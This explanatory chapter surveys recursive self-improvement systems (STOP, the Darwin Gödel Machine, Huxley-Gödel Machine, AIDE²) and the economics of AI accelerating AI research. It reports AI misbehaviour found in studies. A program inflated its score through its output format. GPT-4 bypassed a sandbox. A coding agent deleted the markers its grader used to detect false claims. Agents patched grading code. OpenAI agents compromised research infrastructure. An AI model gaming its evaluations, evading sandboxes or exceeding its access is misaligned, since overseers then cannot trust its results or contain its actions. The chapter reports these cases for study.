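Testing is an easier alternative to proving that a rewrite is an improvement. The program runs the old and new versions on a set of tasks and keeps whichever does better. It needs no axioms about how the language model behaves, because it can observe the result.

The drawback of tests is that they can favor the worse version. Suppose the old version can solve 50% of tasks of some kind and the new one 55%. If each attempts a separate set of 60 tasks, the new version will score lower about a quarter of the time. Detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 1,600 tasks each. Unlike a proof, which covers everything its axioms describe, a test also covers only the tasks in it.

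*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built around a language model. Its central program, the improver, receives a piece of code and a way of scoring it. The first improver prompts the model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best. Since the improver is also code, it can take itself as input.

For this, an improver needs a score of its own. Zelikman and colleagues take the average score of the programs it produces. If *D* is a set of tasks, each with a starting program *s* and a scoring function *u*, and *L* is the language model, the score of an improver *I* is

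$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u(I(u,s,L)).$$

In each round, the current improver searches for an improver with a higher score, and the one it returns runs the next round. This is recursive self-improvement in the sense used here, although only the harness changes. Zelikman and colleagues say it is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same.

The test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a row of ten bits with a label, which depends on whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new rows. Over three rounds of self-improvement, average performance on new examples rose with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%.

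The improvers GPT-3.5 wrote were usually based on reasonable ideas but badly implemented. One replaced random bits of text, which did little harm to a short solution but ruined the improver's longer code. Others returned their input unchanged by mistake, which stopped further progress. Recursion makes such faults more harmful, because a damaged improver has to fix them.

GPT-4's improvers used several well-known search methods, such as keeping the best few candidates and working on all of them. One improver also beat the original on five tasks it had not practised on. It scored 75% on a logic problem called 3-SAT, where the original scored 21%, but on an assignment problem the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

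Some programs got around the limits instead. In the puzzle, one returned its predictions in an unexpected format, so the scoring code reported an accuracy of more than 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues also asked for 10,000 improvements to code that included a sandbox, a safety setting that restricted what the code could do. GPT-4 wrote code that bypassed the sandbox in 0.42% of cases, and a written warning made no significant difference. GPT-4's comments usually gave efficiency as the reason for the bypass.

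### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad change can spoil everything that follows. The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues keeps an archive of versions. Each version is a coding agent, a harness that lets a language model read, write and run code. The first agent had just two tools, one for typing commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each cycle:

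1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scorers have an advantage, and so do agents with few children.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks, and if it can still edit code, another 50. The most promising agents try 200 in total.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

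In a simplified version of the first step, the system weights each agent by its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that scores 40% and has no children gets 0.4, so it is four times as likely to become the next parent, though no agent's chance ever falls to zero.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that require changing existing software. The best score rose from 20% to 50%. On 200 tasks, chance typically moves a score of 50% by 3 or 4 points, so it cannot explain a 30-point gain. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

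The agents added sensible, quite ordinary features. They learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a single string, instead of handling the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. These features helped other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. Results were less even when agents were moved to the other benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's score, but the one evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

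Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent wrote every change, rather than its improved descendants. This version improved at first but soon slowed down. Because it still had the archive and the tests, its slowdown is the study's best evidence that recursion helped. Another version kept only its latest working agent, so a poor change made later improvements harder to find. It also did worse than the full system. The archive let the full system recover from two drops in score in the lineage of its best agent. At cycles 4 and 56, a new agent scored below its parent but later had better descendants.

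A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in language model fees. The resulting agent was comparable to the best openly available, human-designed agent whose results the benchmark's team had checked, but behind the best closed ones. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve.

They also tried using the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. Like Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic, one agent raised its score without fixing the problem. It removed the markers that the scoring code relied on to detect such claims.

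Researchers have since lost confidence in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. These faults make the 50% score hard to interpret as a measure of coding ability. They affect the comparison with the 20% score less, because both agents used the same model and faced the same tests. But part of the gain could still come from a harness that is better at drawing out solutions the model had seen in training. The gain on Polyglot, which models are less likely to have trained on, suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

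### Judging parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is often wrong. They compared the scores used to choose parents in two earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, with how well each agent's line eventually did. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

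Their system therefore judges a parent by its whole clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the tests passed by everyone in the clade and divides by the number of tests they took:

$$\text{clade score} = \frac{\text{tests passed by the clade}}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed by the clade}}.$$

For example, agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its three children pass 15, 12 and 9 of 60. The clade score is 66 out of 240, or 27.5%. Agent B passes only 24 tests, but its children pass 33, 36 and 30. Its clade score is 123 out of 240, or 51%, so B is the better parent despite being the weaker coder. The correlation between clade score and later success was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

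The system draws a random value for each agent from the range that the results so far make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw, which isn't always the one with the highest clade score. An agent whose clade has had few tests has a wide range, so it still gets picked sometimes. The system also runs tests one at a time, so it can stop testing a new agent that keeps failing.

Wang and colleagues' best agent scored 56.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the two earlier methods, and it took less than half the computing time to find. These percentages are consistent with 34, 32 and 30 tasks solved out of 60. If that was the sample size, the difference in accuracy is slight and the saving in computing time is the more convincing result.

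Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, prove that someone who knew every agent's true long-term potential could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. But they assume that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent's performance matters. In addition, the clade score only estimates that potential. Children inherit their parent's tools and whatever it added to them, so a clade may score well because it started from good code rather than because its members are good at rewriting code.

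### AIDE²: a research agent that rewrites a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that do AI research. Its system, AIDE², has one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measurable goal, such as making a model's predictions more accurate. It edits the code repeatedly, checking a public score after each attempt, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data the agent never sees. The agent's grade is its average private score over all the tasks. The tasks come from machine learning, competitive programming and the design of harnesses for other agents.

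In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of the previous research agents and rewrites the best one. The system keeps the new version only if its grade is higher. Every version has the same budget, so an agent can't raise its grade just by spending more. The private data also makes it harder to succeed by exploiting quirks of the public score.

The main run took eight days. Of 99 proposed rewrites, the system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. It accepted rewrites at steps 2 and 6, then less often, at steps 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

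The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final one chooses among five styles of drafting, such as cautious or aggressive. It favours styles that have done well but keeps trying the others, and every five steps it tries a different style on its best solution. It also replaces the full history of its attempts with a short summary. This made its typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two of the outside benchmarks, and it lets the agent fit more attempts into the same budget.

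Not all the additions were useful. One rule, meant to avoid choosing a solution with a lucky score, never changed a choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the outside test runs. Another addition patched one task's scoring program, which had crashed on every test case if any one of them failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired this fault instead of exploiting it. Even so, some of the rise in the grade may come from scoring that no longer crashed, and an agent that can patch its own grading could also patch it to inflate its grade.

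### Did the gains carry over?

The winning grade may also be partly due to luck, because it is the highest of many. If none of the rewrites had made any real difference and grades typically varied by 0.03 through chance, the best of 99 would still be about 0.075 above the average, as large as the rise in the main run. Srikanth and colleagues reduced the noise by running each task several times. More importantly, they tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection.

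The benchmarks cover programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench), research code (FML-Bench) and the physics part of a weather forecasting model (WeatherBench 2). For comparison, the authors included a human-built agent that Weco AI developed over two years. All five authors work at Weco, which runs that agent in production, so they have a commercial interest in agents of this kind. The ± figures in the table are standard errors, and higher scores are better.

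| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

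The final agent beat the first one on all four benchmarks, so the improvement was not just luck in the selection. Its lead over the human-built agent is less consistent. It is clearly ahead on the programming contests and level on the research code, and its lead on the machine learning competitions is only about as large as the standard error. The large difference in the weather result comes from only one task, with three attempts per agent. Both improved agents found much the same good solution every time, while the human-built agent found a comparable one at most once. The agents from steps 47 and 85 are also hard to rank, since each has the higher average on two of the benchmarks.

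Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the agents had become better at gaming scores. They asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, then put that code into real training programs to see whether the speed-up survived. The rate of gaming fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The drop is encouraging because the grade did not directly reward agents for gaming less. But with only 38 cases per agent, the final agent and the human-built one differ by just three cases.

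### The ignition test

In the main run, Weco's human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites, so none came from the agents it had improved. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted version became the starting point for the next. The definition used here also requires the improved version to carry out the next round, as it did in STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

They tested this separately, in what they call the ignition test. They started six new runs of 50 steps from the research agent from step 47. In three runs, the human-built agent proposed the rewrites, as before. In the other three, the agent from step 47 proposed them, so it began by rewriting its own code. If it had been better at improving code than the human-built agent, its runs should have ended with higher grades.

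The improved agent's runs ended at 0.780 on average, and the human-built agent's at 0.782. The improved agent's runs reached their final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but grades varied too much between runs for three per agent to show which was better. More runs would have been too expensive, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The lack of any obvious loss of ability is still useful to know, because an agent selected for research tasks might have been poor at making improvements.

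Von Neumann's threshold concerns whether a machine can produce others at least as complex as itself, and this test applies the same criterion to skill at improvement. A clear win would have been evidence of feedback, but it would not have established compounding. Compounding would require the agents from the improved loop to be better improvers themselves, and so on for several rounds. Even then, the gains might be too small for the feedback to sustain itself. The ignition test also covered only one promotion, since the agent from step 47 remained the improver for all 50 steps, however good its successors became.

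### Recursive improvement can still be bounded

Improvement is recursive when the system itself does the improving, whether or not the gains ever reach a limit. A recursive system can reach a limit quickly, and human engineers can improve a machine for decades without any recursion. In the systems described here, much of the limit comes from what the program could not change.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Evaluator |
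|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko (Traveller) | Heuristics and fleet designs | The rules of the game | Simulated battles, worth numbers and Lenat |
| Gödel machine (theory) | Any of its software | The hardware's basic operations | A utility function, at first the designer's |
| STOP | The improver | The language model | Scores on chosen tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's harness | The language model, the archive rules and the choice of parents | A coding benchmark |
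| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's harness | The language model and the search rules | A coding benchmark |
| AIDE² (main run) | The research agent's harness | Both language models, the outer agent and the acceptance rule | Private scores on chosen tasks |

The fixed weights matter most in the four systems that use language models. A harness controls what the model reads, how often it tries and which answers to keep. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts. A harness that makes 20 attempts and can recognise a correct one will succeed about 88% of the time. If the model never solves the problem, extra attempts achieve nothing. The harness may still help by splitting the problem into easier parts, but there is a limit to what it can get out of the same model. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent's score rose further, but the new model came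 from Anthropic. They suggest letting future agents rewrite their own training programs, which they left out because training a model takes so much computation.

A fixed evaluator sets a different limit. No agent can score more than 100% on SWE-bench, and near that score the benchmark can't distinguish a better agent from an equally good one. For this reason, Chen and colleagues reserve the term open-ended recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement and have no fixed external standard. By that definition, the Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded, although its paper's subtitle refers to open-ended evolution.

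Some other systems, including Gödel Agent and HyperAgents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes them as "fully open-ended". Being able to edit more of the code allows a wider range of changes, but it doesn't guarantee continued improvement. Even the Gödel machine, which can edit all of its software, might end its own self-improvement. Schmidhuber notes that if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the best rewrite may delete the proof searcher.

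Letting a program change its own evaluator would not be enough either. The program would no longer be limited by a fixed benchmark, but it could raise its score by making the test easier, which takes less work than becoming more capable. The Gödel machine has some protection against this, because it can change its utility function only if it proves that the change is better by the old one. Programs that rely on tests have no such proof. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, evolving the tasks along with the agents, so that new challenges replace those the agents have mastered. Something would still have to decide which new tasks were worth solving. People made that choice for the systems in the table, from Eurisko to AIDE².

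## Does AI now speed up the making of AI enough to sustain itself?

The agents in AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite only the code around a language model. The model itself came from a company, which produces each new model through a much larger process. Researchers choose ideas and test them, engineers write the training code, data centres run it, and customers and investors pay for everything. AI models now do part of this work, so they can influence the weights of their successors. The ignition test measured whether one improved agent was also a better improver, and its result was inconclusive. The same question applies to a whole company, or to the whole industry.

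### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that such a process would run away. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

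In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that a machine might design a better one, but they don't accept that an intelligence explosion must follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, or the work may stall for lack of something that intelligence alone can't supply. They therefore separate two conditions that people often confuse. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. It is self-sustaining when progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. AI could meet the first condition without the second.

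### A simple model of the feedback

Say that people improve AI by one unit, and that the better AI then helps to produce *r* further units. Those produce *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The table counts the people's original unit as the first round.

| *r* | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
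| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57.3 | No limit |

Feedback doubles the value of what people contribute when *r* = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *r* = 0.9. A tenfold gain would transform a research laboratory, but progress would still dwindle if people stopped contributing, because it continues without them only if *r* is at least 1.

It is hard to tell from the early rounds which case applies. After five rounds, the total is 4.1 for 0.9 and 6.1 for 1.1, a gap that rough measurements could easily miss. If a round takes six months, five rounds take two and a half years.

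In practice *r* will change, and there is good reason to expect it to fall as researchers use up the easier discoveries. If it starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.1 after each round, the rounds add 1, 1.2, 1.32 and 1.32 units, and then less and less. Progress accelerates over the first three rounds, but the total eventually levels off at about 8.4.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which AI could produce a temporary spurt of this kind. One is a low ceiling on improvement. Software that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. The other is a step that AI doesn't improve. Half of the computing power for a training run might go on a process that AI can optimise and half on one that it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient would then cut the total by 45%, and making it a million times as efficient would cut it by just under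 50%.

### What recursive criticality adds

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks *r* down into three quantities that researchers might be able to measure separately:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\text{gain} \times \text{share that gets through}}{\text{hardening}}.$$

The gain is how much a small rise in AI's research ability would increase research productivity if nothing got in the way. Only a share of that increase occurs, because reviewers may reject the AI's code or its experiments may have to wait for chips. Burtsev calls this share operational closure, which, unlike a lunar factory's closure, does not refer to parts and materials. Hardening is how much harder further progress becomes after the same rise in ability.

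In an example with invented numbers, a small improvement in AI raises research productivity by 3%, but only 60% of that gain gets through, and the next improvement is 2% harder to make. Then $\mathcal{R}$ is 3 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.9, and the effect of each improvement dies away. If the laboratory clears a backlog in code review and 80% gets through, $\mathcal{R}$ rises to 1.2, above the threshold of 1, without a more intelligent model. This is why Burtsev argues that self-amplification depends on how the development process works and need not begin at any particular level of capability.

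Fast progress doesn't prove that $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 either. In the basic model, extra money and researchers speed everything up, including the arrival of harder problems, so $\mathcal{R}$ stays the same. The time it takes to build a successor also limits growth, because an improvement can't help with research until it is in a working model. With $\mathcal{R}$ at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 20% every six months, however many chips the laboratory has.

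Measurements inside a single company could miss self-amplifying improvement across several, because companies also learn from one another through papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. For example, if each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories yields 0.7 more units there and 0.4 at the other, neither laboratory could sustain itself alone. But if both improve by one unit, each then gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units, so the pair is self-amplifying.

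Burtsev also simulates how long AI would take to reach two capability thresholds. Without feedback, it takes 24 and 96 years. Even feedback too weak for $\mathcal{R}$ ever to reach 1 shortens these times to 21 and 74 years, and the strongest feedback shortens them to 4.5 and 5. Burtsev chose values for the gain and the hardening to illustrate different kinds of behaviour. Nobody has measured either, so these times aren't forecasts.

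### What the companies have measured

Google DeepMind gave an early example of this feedback in 2025 with AlphaEvolve. In this system, Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the system builds on the best versions. One of its programs, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Gemini thus helped to train its successors, but a single saving of 1% is far too small to sustain a series of further savings. People also chose the problems and wrote the tests.

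Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the number of lines doesn't reflect their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

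Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results can be compared because everyone starts with the same code, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient that code was. Real training code has much less waste to remove, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training.

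A model's choice of what to try next is harder to score than its speed. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A version of Claude that could see how the session ended judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. But the models won only about 20% of comparisons at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well. Mythos Preview may therefore be good at helping researchers out of detours without having better judgement than they do overall.

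In another experiment, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. Two researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

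In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that level 4 accounted for 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that level would require AI to identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

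Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure who does the work, not how much faster it goes. A laboratory could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and gain little speed if the remaining tasks limited its pace.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

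Spending on agents has also risen steeply, from very little a day for the median researcher at the start of the year to more than $600 by mid-August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that a jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Higher spending does not show that the researchers achieved more. They also ran a record number of experiments each, though OpenAI notes that they had far more computing power than in 2025.

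OpenAI's agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called both the 2026 and 2028 targets plausible, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*.

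### How long a task can a model finish by itself?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a measure of autonomy that doesn't come from the companies. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon refers to the person's time, and the model may finish much sooner.

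Anthropic's summary of METR's results gives Claude Opus 3 a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. The last increase amounts to three doublings in a year, or one every four months, compared with one every seven months in the earlier trend.

METR later estimated that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new, longer tasks. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so they can't show whether the trend has since sped up, continued or slowed.

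The measure is also of little use for predicting performance on long projects, because a success rate of 50% is low for work with many dependent steps. If a project has ten such steps and nobody corrects mistakes, a model that completes each step half the time will finish about one project in a thousand. At 80% per step, it will finish about one in nine. Research also includes deciding which tasks are worth doing, but METR chooses the tasks for the models.

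Two studies cited by Cunningham and colleagues looked at less well-defined research, with mixed results. *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that AI-generated ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. But *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research, found weaknesses in both research judgement and execution. Better tests can help a system check its results, but somebody first has to choose what is worth testing. Chen and colleagues regard this choice of research direction as the bottleneck that keeps people involved.

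### Why eight times the code has not doubled the pace

Anthropic's overall assessment is much more modest than its figures for code. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company concluded in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI has made research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose writing code takes 40 days of a 100-day project. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes 5 days and the project takes 65, which is only about one and a half times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole can get. It already applies at Anthropic, where Claude writes so much code that the bottleneck is now the time people need to review it.

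Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how much faster research would have to become for progress to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their estimate holds the supply of chips fixed and has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that AI of a given capability takes a third as much computing power to train. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. So 1% more research effort has gone with about 1% more efficiency.
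2. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more efficiency.
3. Each extra point therefore takes about 15% more research effort. The process sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher adds at least that much effort.

Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would pass the test if switching to Opus 4.8 made research at least 15% more productive.

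Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. The two models are 16 points apart. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's poll suggests, the gain is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have required staff to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger.

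They call this a rough calculation, and its result could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and it concerns people's own tasks, while research also depends on computing power. If research as a whole is less than twice as fast, the gain is at most about 4% per point. The 15% threshold may also be too low, because it leaves out the computing power agents use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs now grow twice as fast as efficiency, the threshold doubles to about 30%.

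But an average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. The available figures are consistent with a fourfold gain made up of one doubling over the first 12 points and another over the last four. The gain would then have been about 6% per point at first and 19% recently, and the recent rate would be above the threshold. The answer "not yet" is plausible, but it would be much more certain if companies published how they divide research spending between people, experiments and agents.

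### Why some researchers expect compounding soon

Those who expect AI to sustain its own progress soon can point out that nearly every measure is rising, and that some have risen very quickly. They also doubt that what humans still contribute is as special as it seems. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well, and rarely from flashes of genius. On this view, models may eventually learn good research judgement, as they learned to explain jokes.

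Even if models never learn to choose research directions well, Anthropic expects acceleration to compound, because people could spend all their time choosing directions and each of them could direct far more work. But more work alone wouldn't necessarily make acceleration compound. If researchers try their best ideas first, each additional experiment helps less, and delegation could speed up research once without making later gains any easier.

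In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) a related question, whether growth in effective computing power (chips and algorithms combined) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Those forecasts came before most of the gains reported in 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of the dangers of faster progress and called on companies to slow down voluntarily.

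### The people, experiments and chips still in the loop

Sceptics expect the work that AI can't yet speed up to limit overall progress. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might improve rapidly at work that can be checked automatically, such as optimising code, well before it improves at work whose results are harder to judge. It could then become very good at raising benchmark scores while contributing little to the larger breakthroughs that would keep research going.

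Experiments take computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of models. If a thousand AI researchers propose a thousand times as many experiments but have the same chips to run them on, most of the experiments will have to wait. Better researchers would choose more informative experiments, which could partly make up for the shortage of chips, but nobody knows by how much. A study that tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power in AI research was inconclusive.

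Some new algorithms may also need larger training runs before they show any benefit. Cunningham and colleagues describe research which found that algorithmic progress had been faster at large scale than at small scale. If that is generally true of AI, automated researchers could invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for bigger data centres. But the finding may only reflect where people looked, because companies were building larger models every year and had much more reason to search for methods that worked at large scale than for ones that saved a small laboratory money.

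Chips could become part of the feedback too, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Companies already benefit from this, though investors expecting future returns have paid for much of the spending so far. This is slower than rewriting software because people have to build factories, power stations and data centres, and AI can't make its own hardware any more than a RepRap can make its own motors. In the United States, local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

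Both people's decisions and the supply of chips affected the pace of work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. They moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models, so total use in the training work that OpenAI analysed barely changed.
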